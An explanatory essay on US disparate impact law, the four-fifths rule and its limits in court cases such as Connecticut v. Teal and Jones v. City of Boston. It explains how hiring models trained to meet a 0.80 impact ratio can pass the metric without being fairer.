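# Whether legal fairness thresholds catch harms from models that optimize proxies

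## The legal test, the four-fifths ratio and the two kinds of proxy

In United States discrimination law, a person who brings a disparate impact claim argues that a neutral practice, such as a test that every job applicant takes, disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. They don't have to prove that the employer intended the harm. Disparate treatment is a separate claim that someone was treated worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring and promotion. They would generally look further when one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

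Employers in 1978 sorted applicants with written tests, diplomas and interviews. Many now use learned models, which find patterns in past data and use them to predict something about an applicant, such as whether she will still be in the job after two years. Developers often check these models against the four-fifths ratio, and some build them to meet it. Whether a model that meets the ratio still harms the people the law protects depends on what the ratio measures, what the model predicts and which data it uses.

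### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed job discrimination but left the status of employment tests unclear. Congress had allowed "any professionally developed ability test" that an employer did not design, intend or use to discriminate. Some employers took this as permission to use any test a professional had written, whatever its effect, as long as they did not mean to exclude anyone. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, disagreed. From 1966 it held that intent was irrelevant, and that an employer whose test screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants had to show that the test fairly measured or predicted job performance.

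Black employees sued Duke Power for requiring a high school diploma or a pass on intelligence tests for hiring or transfer into certain jobs at a generating plant. The company did not intend these requirements to measure the ability to learn any particular job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a practice only by showing business necessity. The Court added that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that the Act forbids discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority".

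Eighteen years later, the Court cut the doctrine back in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Selmi (2012), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, describes the decision as rewriting who must prove business necessity. The burden moved from the employer to the employee, and according to vLex's *Antidiscrimination Legislation (Update 2a)*, the standard also dropped to a "reasonable business justification". Congress returned the burden to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act's stated purposes, which the EEOC reprints in *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991), include codifying the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used them before *Wards Cove*.

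A case now runs in three steps. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms, gives the example of an employer that requires every applicant to pass a physical agility test. A woman who fails the test and sues must first make a prima facie case, usually with statistics showing that the test disproportionately screens out women. If she does, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which requires evidence that it measures skills needed for this job rather than applicants' general abilities. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, such as another test that predicts performance about as well and excludes fewer women. Raghavan and Kim report in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that very few cases succeed this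 way.

Adverse impact is the agencies' term for a gap in selection rates large enough to call for justification. This statistical finding is part of the first step of the legal test. An employer can have adverse impact without being liable if the practice is necessary for the job and nobody can point to a better one.

### The four-fifths rule

By the end of 1976, federal agencies were using two different sets of guidelines on employment tests. On 25 August 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice replaced both with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under section 4D of the codified text (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse ...". The agencies generally will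 not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence.

Suppose an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here it is 0.67 / 0.90 = 0.74, which is below 0.80 and indicates adverse impact. If the employer had selected 72% of Black applicants, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the practice would have passed.

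The boundary case matters because a developer who builds to the rule will tend to land near it. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) has a worked example with four groups:

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Adverse impact indicated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 | No (highest rate) |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 | No |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 | No |
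| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 | Yes |

A higher ratio means a smaller disparity, and a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes. When people say a model is "just under the threshold", they mean that its disparity is just small enough to pass, so its ratio is 0.80 or slightly above.

The agencies explained why they adopted the four-fifths rule of thumb in the preamble to their guidelines, published in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978). They wanted a practical way to keep their own attention on serious discrepancies, and they stated that the rule was not a legal definition of discrimination. Some employers and professionals had asked for a test of statistical significance instead, but the agencies refused because most employers do not hire enough people into most jobs for such a test to be of much use. Some civil rights groups objected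 that the rule would let unlawful discrimination through. In March 1979, about six months after publishing the guidelines, the agencies addressed this objection by asking whether the rule meant they would tolerate up to 20% discrimination. They answered that it did not, because the ratio was only a basis for drawing an initial inference and requesting more information.

Meeting the ratio could save employers money, though. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it or justifies it in some other lawful way. An employer with no adverse impact doesn't have to do either. Validation means showing that the procedure is related to the job. An employer might show a statistical relationship between test scores and job performance, or show that the test samples the work directly, as a typing test does for a typist. A third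 method is to identify a psychological trait behind good performance, such as leadership, and show that the test measures it. Validation costs money and requires specialists. The guidelines also make the search for less harmful alternatives part of any validity study, and the American Psychological Association warned that rigid enforcement of that duty would be a substantial expense for smaller employers.

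So an employer could comply either by proving that the test worked or by eliminating the gap. Before the guidelines were final, psychologists told the agencies that the draft encouraged the use of invalid procedures as long as those procedures had no adverse impact. In response, the agencies added that any procedure should be as job-related as possible, but they still let employers choose between validating a procedure and eliminating the gap.

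The agencies also decided to look first at the "bottom line", meaning the result of the whole selection process. If an employer's overall hiring showed no adverse impact, they would not usually examine each component. The preamble describes how an employer could keep a written test unrelated to the job that screens out minority applicants, then make up the numbers by hiring enough of the minority applicants who pass. Employee representatives protested that the right to be free of discrimination belongs to individuals, so hiring some members of a group cannot excuse discrimination against others. The agencies left that legal question open and said that a rejected applicant could still sue.

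Courts have mostly treated the ratio as a benchmark and declined to make it the test of liability. In 2026 the guidelines themselves are under attack, and the Justice Department argues that they push employers to balance their workforces by race.

### Statistical and practical significance

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hired 30% of men and 20% of women, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67, well short of 0.80. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and hired 30 men and 20 women. The other had 10 of each and hired three men and two women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would again have been 0.67, this time against men. The small firm could not have passed with five hires from two groups of equal size, because the most even split possible is three to two.

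The ratio measures only the size of an effect. Statistical significance depends on how often a gap at least this large would occur by chance if the practice treated both groups alike. For the firm with 100 applicants of each sex, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives a probability of about 10%, which is suggestive but above the conventional 5% cutoff. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.67, but the probability drops below one in a million.

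Under Section 4D, a gap larger than the four-fifths ratio allows may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual. A smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying.

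Practical significance means that the gap is big enough to matter. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives the example of a rule against hiring anyone who has an arrest record. Suppose the rule disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and a national sample is large enough to rule out chance. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact despite the ratio.

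The arrest example shows a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of selection rates changes little even if failure rates differ greatly between groups. Raghavan and Kim compare two employers. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, so its ratio is 0.75 and it fails the test with a gap of half a percentage point. The other hires 90% and 73%, so its ratio is 0.81 and it passes with a gap of 17 points. They are right that it is far from obvious which employer does more damage to equal opportunity.

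Significance tests can miss real discrimination in a small dataset, and they will flag differences too small to matter in a very large one. A vendor whose software scores millions of applicants will nearly always find a statistically significant gap somewhere, so for large systems the argument has to be about the gap's size and cause.

### Proxy features and proxy targets

The word "proxy" covers two problems in a learned model, one with its inputs and one with the outcome it predicts. They need different fixes, because removing an input does not change the outcome being predicted. A proxy feature is an input that is predictive at least partly because it tracks a protected trait, as a postcode can track race in a lending model. A proxy target is the measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of the one its users care about. For example, a parole board wants to know who will commit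 another crime, but its records show only who was convicted of one.

Withholding a trait such as race or sex, and its best-known stand-ins, from a model often fails to keep other proxies out. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) explain why in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. Their example is a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. The insurer has no genetic test results, but group members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims.

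A little probability shows what is going on. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $T$ the trait that the law puts off limits and $X$ everything the model is allowed to use. The best prediction available from $X$ is

$$E[Y \mid X] = \sum_t P(T = t \mid X)\, E[Y \mid X, T = t].$$

The term $P(T = t \mid X)$ is an estimate of the forbidden trait from the permitted data. If the trait helps predict the outcome in a way that nothing else in the data does, a model trained for accuracy gets closer to the best prediction by including this estimate, even if nobody asks for it. In the insurance case, suppose that 30% of people with the variant make a claim and 10% of people without it do, and that half of the group's members carry the variant, compared with 1% of everyone else. The best estimate is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 20%, for a member and 10.2% for a non-member, so members pay roughly double. If the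 insurer deletes the membership field, any other recorded behaviour that differs between carriers and non-carriers can take its place, with less precision. This is why Prince and Schwarcz expect that a model denied the intuitive proxies will mostly use less intuitive ones.

They define proxy discrimination narrowly, as a practice that is useful to the firm at least partly because it produces the disparate impact. One can test for it by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the suspect feature still predicts anything. With genetic status included, membership of the Facebook group would probably stop predicting claims, which would make it a proxy for genetics. With race included, membership would still predict claims, so it would not be a proxy for race, and the fact that Black customers would bear most of the cost would be ordinary disparate impact.

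Prince and Schwarcz call this outcome virtually inevitable, but only where the trait has predictive power that other data cannot capture more directly. Genetic risk in insurance is a good example because the trait causes the outcome being predicted. The case is weaker where a trait only stands in for something measurable. If race predicted success in a job only because of unequal access to college, recording who had graduated would remove the extra information that race provided. Richer data would therefore make this sort of proxying less likely, though the gap in hiring could persist.

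*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveyed earlier work and found no single clear definition of the term, only a cluster of related concerns. Some definitions require only that a feature correlate with the protected trait. Others require that the model actually use the feature, and others depend on what somebody intended. The correlation-only definition is too broad. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a model that uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is plainly using it for what it reveals about the disease. If correlation were sufficient, almost any variable would be a proxy for something, and an auditor who looked for proxies would always find one.

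Tschantz mentions the parole board's problem but sets it aside because his subject is the inputs. Some people who reoffend are never caught, and some convictions are false. If police watch one group more closely than another, the same conduct leads to more reconvictions in that group, and a model that predicts reconviction perfectly will overstate how dangerous the group's members are. An auditor checking the model's accuracy would miss this, because they would be comparing its predictions with the same skewed records.

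The four-fifths ratio has an advantage here because it uses only the model's decisions and each person's group, so errors in the recorded outcome cannot distort it. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that trains a model on its own past hiring decisions. If the firm used to discriminate, measures that compare the model's predictions with those decisions will fail to detect the bias, but a comparison of selection rates can still expose it. However, the ratio does not measure whether the model chose the right people. A model that picks applicants at random from each group at the same rate would pass, even though it is useless for hiring.

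### Specification gaming

In AI research, specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of a stated objective without achieving its purpose. When the objective is an impact ratio, the gaming can happen in two places.

Raghavan and Kim describe ordinary machine-learning training as an instruction to find the model that makes the most accurate predictions on the data. Automatically enforcing the four-fifths rule adds the condition that the ratio of selection rates must be at least 0.80. The optimization procedure then returns the model that scores best under that instruction. If the developer left out something else she cared about, such as the model not relying heavily on where a candidate went to college, nothing in the procedure ensures it. She may not have intended the result or even know about it.

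The other place is the developer's own conduct, which the training code does not record. A model's impact ratio depends on the people it is tested on, and before the model goes into use, the developer largely chooses those people. A firm worried that its model under-selects one group can add well-qualified members of that group to the test data, which raises the measured ratio without changing the model. To make a statistically significant disparity less likely, it can use a smaller dataset. It can also pick the one cutoff score at which the groups' pass rates happen to be close, even though the model's ranking strongly favours one group and recruiters work from that ranking.

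Much of what developers do falls between gaming and honest repair. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers commonly build a model, compare selection rates across groups, remove the data that contribute to any significant gap, and rebuild until the model passes. Firms describe this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination. A lawyer would also recommend it to a client who wanted to keep plaintiffs from making a prima facie case, and the ratio is the same under either motive. Pressure to pass can also do some good. Several models may predict about equally well on the same data but differ greatly in their disparities, and a developer with no reason to compare selection rates may never look for one with smaller disparities.

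## Two court cases in which passing the ratio did not end the claim

The 1978 guidelines left open whether an employer could excuse a test that screened out Black applicants by hiring enough of the Black applicants who passed. The Supreme Court answered that question four years later in *Connecticut v. Teal*. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Boston addressed the ratio itself, in a case about a drug test that nearly every officer passed.

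### Connecticut v. Teal

Connecticut's Department of Income Maintenance had provisionally promoted Winnie Teal and three other Black employees to welfare eligibility supervisor, and they had done the job for almost two years. To keep it, they had to go through a selection process that started with a written test. All four took the test in December 1978 and failed, which ended their candidacy.

Black candidates scored 6.7 percentage points lower than white candidates on average. The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the effect, but the gap in pass rates was still large. The four employees sued in April 1979, arguing that the test excluded Black candidates disproportionately and had not been shown to relate to the job. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state chose its supervisors from those who had passed. It considered their past performance, their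 supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a label the state disputed.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the written test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 0.59 |

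Black candidates' pass rate on the test was well below four-fifths of white candidates' rate. By the end of the process, however, Black candidates had the higher promotion rate, and white candidates' ratio was below four-fifths. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court did not, and the Supreme Court ruled for the employees five to four.

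Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, started from the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that tend to deprive "any individual of employment opportunities". Teal lost her opportunity to compete when she failed the test, and the promotion of eleven other Black employees did not give it back. Brennan compared her to a mother in an earlier case, whose would-be employer refused to hire women with preschool children. That employer could not defend itself by pointing out that 75 to 80% of the people in the job were women. The state could still win by proving that the test measured skills the job required.

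Justice Powell, dissenting with three colleagues, thought Brennan had confused the aim of the law with the method of proof. He agreed that Title VII protects individuals, but a plaintiff bringing a disparate impact claim proves it with figures about a group. In his view, a plaintiff who used group figures from the first stage could not stop the employer from answering with group figures from the last. His point about symmetry is fair, but the two sets of figures are evidence of different things. The pass rates suggest that the test may have held Teal back for reasons unrelated to the job, and nothing the state did afterwards for other candidates makes that less likely.

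Powell's argument about how employers would respond was stronger. He expected them to drop their tests or pay for expensive validation, and he feared that state and local governments with little money would turn to "simple quota hiring". In a footnote, he also pointed out that an employer could get around the ruling by folding the test score into one overall decision instead of using the test as a separate hurdle. Only the final selections would then count. If Connecticut had done this and still promoted 46 people, but only six of them Black, the promotion rates would have been 12.5% for Black candidates and 15.4% for white candidates. The state would have passed with a ratio of 0.81, even though five fewer Black employees would have become supervisors.

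Many learned models have the form that Powell described. They combine test answers, work history and other inputs into a single score, so there is no intermediate pass rate for a plaintiff to attack. *Teal* matters more where the employer uses the model as a first screen and leaves the final choice to people. The model then plays the same role as the Connecticut test, and balanced hiring among the applicants who pass does not excuse a disparity in its rejections.

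### Jones v. City of Boston

From 1999 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. Anyone who tested positive could submit a second sample. If that didn't clear them, the department fired them unless they agreed to drug rehabilitation and 45 working days of unpaid suspension. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them former officers, sued in 2005. They said they had not used cocaine and that the test produced false positives in the type of hair many Black people have.

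The department had a laboratory test officers' hair for cocaine to find out who used the drug. The plaintiffs' experts argued that powder from other people's drug use settles on hair, that melanin makes it bind more strongly, and that cosmetic treatments more common among Black people make hair more likely to absorb it. If they were right, cocaine in hair was a poor proxy target for cocaine use, and a worse one for Black officers than for white ones. The department's experts disputed all of this, citing studies in which the gap between Black and white positive rates was about the same whether laboratories tested hair, urine or blood. They also noted that no officer in the drug control unit, where exposure on the job was most likely, had ever tested positive.

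Neither side disputed the test counts. From 1999 to 2006, Black officers and cadets took 4,222 tests, and 55 were positive for cocaine. White officers and cadets took about 10,800, and 30 were positive. The pass rates were therefore 98.7% and 99.7%, and the impact ratio was 0.99. Yet if positive results had been unrelated to race, about 24 of the 85 would have come from Black employees, rather than 55.

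In *Jones v. City of Boston*, the trial judge ruled for the city in 2012, relying on the four-fifths rule to conclude that the gap was too small to matter. The appeals court reversed the ruling, holding that plaintiffs can make a prima facie case with a statistically significant gap and need not also prove that the gap is large (Kayatta, 2014).

Part of Kayatta's reasoning concerned how to calculate the ratio. The guidelines do not specify whether the "selection rate" for dismissals is the share of people who keep their jobs or the share who lose them. In Boston, the first reading gives 0.99. The second gives 0.21, because white officers were "selected" for dismissal less often. Neither reading works well in general. Kayatta imagined a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. The department passes on the first reading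 because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs. On the second reading, it would fail if it fired one Black officer and nobody else.

He also doubted that courts could apply any other test of practical significance. Statisticians have a conventional cutoff for statistical significance but none for practical significance, so a judge would have to decide case by case whether a gap felt big enough to sue over. Practical significance also depends on how severe the harm is, not just how many people it affects. A small rise in mild side effects may not make a drug unsafe, but the same rise in deaths could be a reason to withdraw it. Similarly, losing a job and being labelled a drug user is severe, even if it happens to only 1% of a group.

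Kayatta acknowledged that the agencies' own guidelines refer to practical significance, that a tiny gap is unlikely to be a sign of hidden intent, and that a plaintiff would struggle to show that another practice would make a small gap smaller. He answered that business necessity and the search for an alternative would deal with cases with small gaps.

The court never resolved a weakness in the statistics. The gap over all eight years was 7.14 standard deviations, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but many of the same people took the test every year. If something about an officer's hair or habits made a positive result likely in 2001, it probably did in 2002 too, so treating the two tests as independent overstates the certainty. The city raised this in one sentence of a footnote to an expert report, so the court declined to consider it. The finding still doesn't depend entirely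 on pooling the years, because the gap was significant in at least three of the eight years taken alone.

### The second appeal and the settlement

The case went back to the trial court, where a new judge again ruled for the city, this time because he found that the test was job-related and that there was no proof the city had refused a better one. On the second appeal, Kayatta (2016), in *Jones v. City of Boston*, agreed with him about business necessity. Both sides accepted that police officers should not use illegal drugs, and nobody had challenged the negative results, which made up more than 98% of the total. A test that correctly cleared almost everyone served the department's needs, even if some of its few positive results were wrong. Massachusetts' Civil Service Commission had already overturned most of the dismissals, ruling that a positive hair test alone did not prove drug use,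 but Kayatta said this was a different question. At this step of a disparate impact case, high overall accuracy can therefore outweigh errors that fall mainly on one group.

The plaintiffs did better with their less discriminatory alternative. They proposed that the department keep the hair test for everyone but give those who tested positive a series of random urine tests, and punish only those who failed one. The department already used random urine tests to monitor officers who returned from rehabilitation, so it would have had difficulty arguing that they were unreliable. Neither side disputed that Black people were no more likely than white people to get a false positive from a urine test. If the hair test was producing false positives for Black officers, the urine tests would clear some of those officers and narrow the gap. The court did not require a large new statistical study to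 show this.

An employer is liable at this stage only if it also "refuses" to adopt the alternative. The plaintiffs' evidence of refusal was an expert's 2003 affidavit proposing it, so the court sent the case to trial only for people whom the department decided to fire or suspend after receiving the affidavit.

A judge heard six days of evidence in 2018 and had still not ruled two years later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jones v. City of Boston*. The parties entered mediation in 2023 and settled that autumn, so no court decided whether the city was liable. Boston, which had stopped using the test in 2021, paid $2.6 million to three officers and a cadet, as the Associated Press' *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023) reported. By 2019 the city had also spent more than $2.1 million on outside lawyers to defend the test in various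 cases, according to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Victory! Multi-Million Dollar Settlement for Black Police Officers*.

Lisa Pirozzolo, who led the plaintiffs' trial team, said in *Righting a Wrong* (2024), a podcast by her law firm WilmerHale, that a former police commissioner had testified to knowing about the adverse impact "pretty early on". If so, the department did not need the ratio to notice the problem. Its defence based on the ratio held up until 2014.

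### The ratio in other courts

Other federal courts had already declined to treat the ratio as decisive. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court said the ratio had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Clady v. Los Angeles County* (1985), the Ninth Circuit noted that courts and commentators had sharply criticised the ratio.

In *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp*, Rendell (2010) considered an Amtrak rule that barred union employees from applying for management posts until they had spent a year in their current job. Two women who had lost management jobs in a restructuring and moved back into union positions could not apply even for posts they had once held or supervised. The trial judge found that their evidence lacked both statistical and practical significance. Rendell called it a close case but reversed the ruling, holding that the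 women did not have to prove practical significance and that statistical significance at the 5% level will typically be enough. Amtrak later settled for $2 million, according to Law360's *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*.

Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. They cite *Isabel v. City of Memphis* in the Sixth Circuit, *Bew v. City of Chicago* in the Seventh, and *Jones* in the First to show that a higher ratio does not automatically clear an employer. A ratio below 0.80 may not be enough to establish disparate impact when the sample is small. The First Circuit rejected a plaintiff's reliance on the ratio for that reason in a 1985 case against the Providence fire department.

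A small gap can still help an employer in some courts. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), Black candidates passed a written examination at 87% of the white rate, and the gap was statistically significant at 2.68 standard deviations. The Second Circuit found no disparate impact, partly because the gap would not have been significant if two more of the 64 Black candidates had passed. Maatman and Riley (2014), writing about *Jones* for employers, noted that the decision's rejection of practical significance set the First Circuit apart from other courts, notably the Tenth Circuit. An employer with a ratio of 0.90 therefore faces different risks in those two circuits.

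### How the rule of thumb became a metric

Many computer scientists met the ratio in another form. A 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{minority})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{majority})} \le 0.8.$$

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how this formula departs from the guidelines. The agencies said that a low ratio would generally count as evidence, but the formula makes it the definition of disparate impact. The guidelines cover employment decisions and compare groups by race, sex or ethnicity, while the formula applies to any yes-or-no decision and any two groups. The formula also uses the majority group as the baseline instead of the group with the highest rate. Developers then built the metric into widely used fairness software, where a user can compute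 "disparate impact" with no plaintiff, business reason or alternative practice involved.

Some of these changes affect whether a ratio passes. In *Teal*, the formula gives 1.70 for the final promotions, which passes. Under the guidelines, the white promotion rate would be divided by the higher Black rate, giving 0.59, which is below the 0.80 threshold. A model with a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes under the guidelines but has disparate impact under the formula.

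Watkins and colleagues also stress that using the formula requires prior choices, such as whom to count. Amtrak's rule kept people from applying, so a comparison of applicants would have missed the people the rule harmed most. The plaintiffs' expert instead built 716 pools, each made up of employees who had held the same job title as someone who got a management post.

Courts use the ratio as a benchmark, so calling it irrelevant to a legal finding goes too far. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court cited it when comparing a 64% pass rate for white candidates on a test with 37.5% for Black and Hispanic candidates. Still, a developer who reports that a model has "no disparate impact" because it scored 0.83 is presenting a ratio as a legal conclusion.

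### What a target of 0.80 protects against

Consider a developer who tunes a model until its ratio is exactly 0.80. In a court that accepts statistical significance alone, her position depends on how many people the model has scored. For two groups of $n$ applicants each, with selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average rate of $\bar{p}$, the gap in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})/n}}.$$

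With selection rates of 50% and 40%, $z$ passes 1.96 once there are about 190 applicants in each group. With rates of 10% and 8%, it passes 1.96 at about 1,600 in each group. A large employer could reach either number in a single hiring season, and a vendor with many clients would reach it sooner. A model built to just meet the four-fifths ratio will therefore usually produce enough evidence for a prima facie case against its use.

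Meeting the ratio may still be worthwhile for an employer, since it generally avoids federal enforcement and the cost of validation. Private plaintiffs are a weaker threat than the case law suggests. Those in *Jones* had eight years of undisputed results by race and free representation from a large law firm, and they still waited 18 years for a settlement. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know how a model scored anyone else, and a figure pooled over many jobs can hide a much worse ratio in one of them. Even mistaken reliance on the ratio can delay a claim, as it did for Boston between 2012 and 2014.

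Significance tests have the opposite problem in very large samples, where even tiny differences are significant. Kayatta's example is a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. The result is statistically significant, although the excess is one flip in a thousand. Suppose that software screens a million men and a million women and selects half of the men. A shortfall of 0.14 percentage points for women, or about 1,400 people, would be significant, with a ratio of 0.997. Under the four-fifths rule, the shortfall could reach ten points, or 100,000 people, before the agencies would normally ask questions. Neither threshold is a sensible way to separate harm from noise at that scale.

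Kayatta expected the need for a large sample to keep small gaps out of court, but this safeguard does little here because a software vendor has a large sample from the start. His other safeguard, the business necessity standard, still applies. Boston met that standard without a trial, and a vendor whose model predicts job performance should often be able to do the same. If the model doesn't predict job performance, a small gap is little reason to keep using it. If the model is useful, a plaintiff who objects to a shortfall of 0.14 points would have to show, with equal confidence, that some alternative would leave a smaller one. Unless that was self-evident, she would need data on a comparable number of applicants.

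## What happens when a model is trained to reach a ratio of 0.80

Connecticut and Boston each chose a test first, and lawyers and experts calculated its impact ratio afterwards. A developer can reverse the order by building the ratio into a model's training, so that the training process searches only for models that pass. In April 2019, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues read the websites of 18 companies selling algorithmic hiring assessments and found three that cited the four-fifths rule (*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2019). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a technical paper on applicant-screening software, still calls the rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact, although courts have declined to make it one.

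### Why the best permitted model lands on the line

Let $A(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$, meaning the share of its predictions that turn out right, and let $r(f)$ be its impact ratio. The developer wants

$$\max_f \; A(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(f) \ge 0.80.$$

Let $f^*$ be the model she would choose if there were no constraint. If it already passes, the constraint changes nothing. Suppose instead that it fails, with a ratio of 0.62, and a colleague suggests a less accurate model $g$ with a ratio of 0.85. She can improve on $g$ by letting $f^*$ decide for a small, randomly chosen share $\varepsilon$ of applicants and leaving the rest to $g$. The accuracy of the mixture is

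$$(1-\varepsilon)\,A(g) + \varepsilon\,A(f^*),$$

which is higher than $A(g)$. Each group's selection rate moves only slightly, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the ratio stays above 0.80. She can do this to any model that passes with room to spare and is less accurate than $f^*$. The best permitted model therefore has a ratio of exactly 0.80.

Developers don't usually mix models by lottery, but they can adjust a cutoff or a penalty in small steps, which has much the same effect. A developer with only a few models to choose from may end up with a ratio noticeably above 0.80. The argument also fails if some model is as accurate as $f^*$ and has a ratio well above 0.80, because then compliance doesn't reduce accuracy. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), equally accurate models with smaller disparities are common, since models can make the same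 number of errors but on different people. But even then, training only for accuracy and a ratio of at least 0.80 doesn't favor a model with a ratio of 0.95 over an equally accurate one with a ratio of 0.80.

A model trained to reach a ratio of 0.80 will often fall below it in use. Suppose its long-run ratio is exactly 0.80, with selection rates of 50% and 40%. The ratio will vary from one batch of applicants to the next, and about half the batches will fall below 0.80. With 1,000 applicants from each group, 95% of batches would have a ratio between roughly 0.73 and 0.88. With 100 from each group, the range is about 0.59 to 1.09.

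The developer would have to aim for a ratio of about 0.87 to fail in only one of every 20 larger batches. No target would keep failures that rare with the smaller batches, because even a model that selects half of each group in the long run would produce a ratio below 0.80, against one group or the other, in roughly one batch in nine.

The figure of one half is also optimistic. The developer knows only the ratio on her test data, not the long-run ratio, and she kept this model because it passed on that data. Some models pass because their ratio happens to be higher on the test data than in the long run. So if a model scored exactly 0.80 at the end of a long search, its long-run ratio is likely to be somewhat lower.

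### Two groups and one ranking

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B take an assessment. Scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. The employer can set the cutoff anywhere.

| Cutoff | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score that 10% of group A reaches | 100 | 37 | 0.37 |
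| Group A's average | 500 | 309 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 standard deviations below group A's average | 816 | 655 | 0.80 |

The scores and the ranking are the same in every row. An employer could truthfully report a ratio of 0.80 for its screening stage and then have recruiters interview from the top of the list. If they stopped at the score that 10% of group A reaches, the ratio among interviewees would be 0.37. A claim that a model "has a ratio of 0.80" means little without the cutoff, and may mean little even with it if nobody uses that cutoff to make the final choice.

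Now suppose the employer can't lower its standard that far and keeps the cutoff at group A's average. To reach 0.80, it needs 400 people from group B, 91 more than passed. It could choose the extra 91 by lot from the 691 who failed, or it could take the 91 with the highest scores. Or its developer might find that some questions have nothing to do with the job and that group B happens to do worse on them. If removing those questions halved the gap between the averages, about 400 members of group B would pass on their own scores.

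All of these give 500 and 400, a ratio of 0.80, so the ratio can't be used to tell them apart. Only the last produces a better assessment. The 91 people drawn by lot would score on average one standard deviation below the cutoff, while the 91 highest scorers among those who failed would score only about an eighth of a standard deviation below it.

The employer could also reach 0.80 by turning away 114 of the 500 group A members who passed. Then 386 people would pass from group A and still 309 from group B. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

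The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race or sex, and drawing lots among the members of one race would be disparate treatment, so no careful employer would do either openly. But a training procedure can come close to the same result without taking race or sex as an input. For example, giving credit for a hobby that is common in group B but irrelevant to the job raises group B's selection rate. The additional people are selected for their hobby, which is not much better than choosing them by lot.

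Some published methods use group membership to choose between models but keep it out of the finished model. Raghavan and Kim reported that these methods had not been widely adopted in practice.

### Passing without a better model

Besides the cutoff, a developer can choose the test data and the size of the test sample, and the two-group example shows how much each choice can change the ratio. Raghavan and Kim add that a developer can also choose the applicant pool.

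At the cutoff that passes 500 people from group A and 309 from group B, the measured ratio is 0.62. If the developer adds 152 well-qualified members of group B to her test data, 461 of the 1,152 people in that group pass, or 40%, and the measured ratio rises to 0.80.

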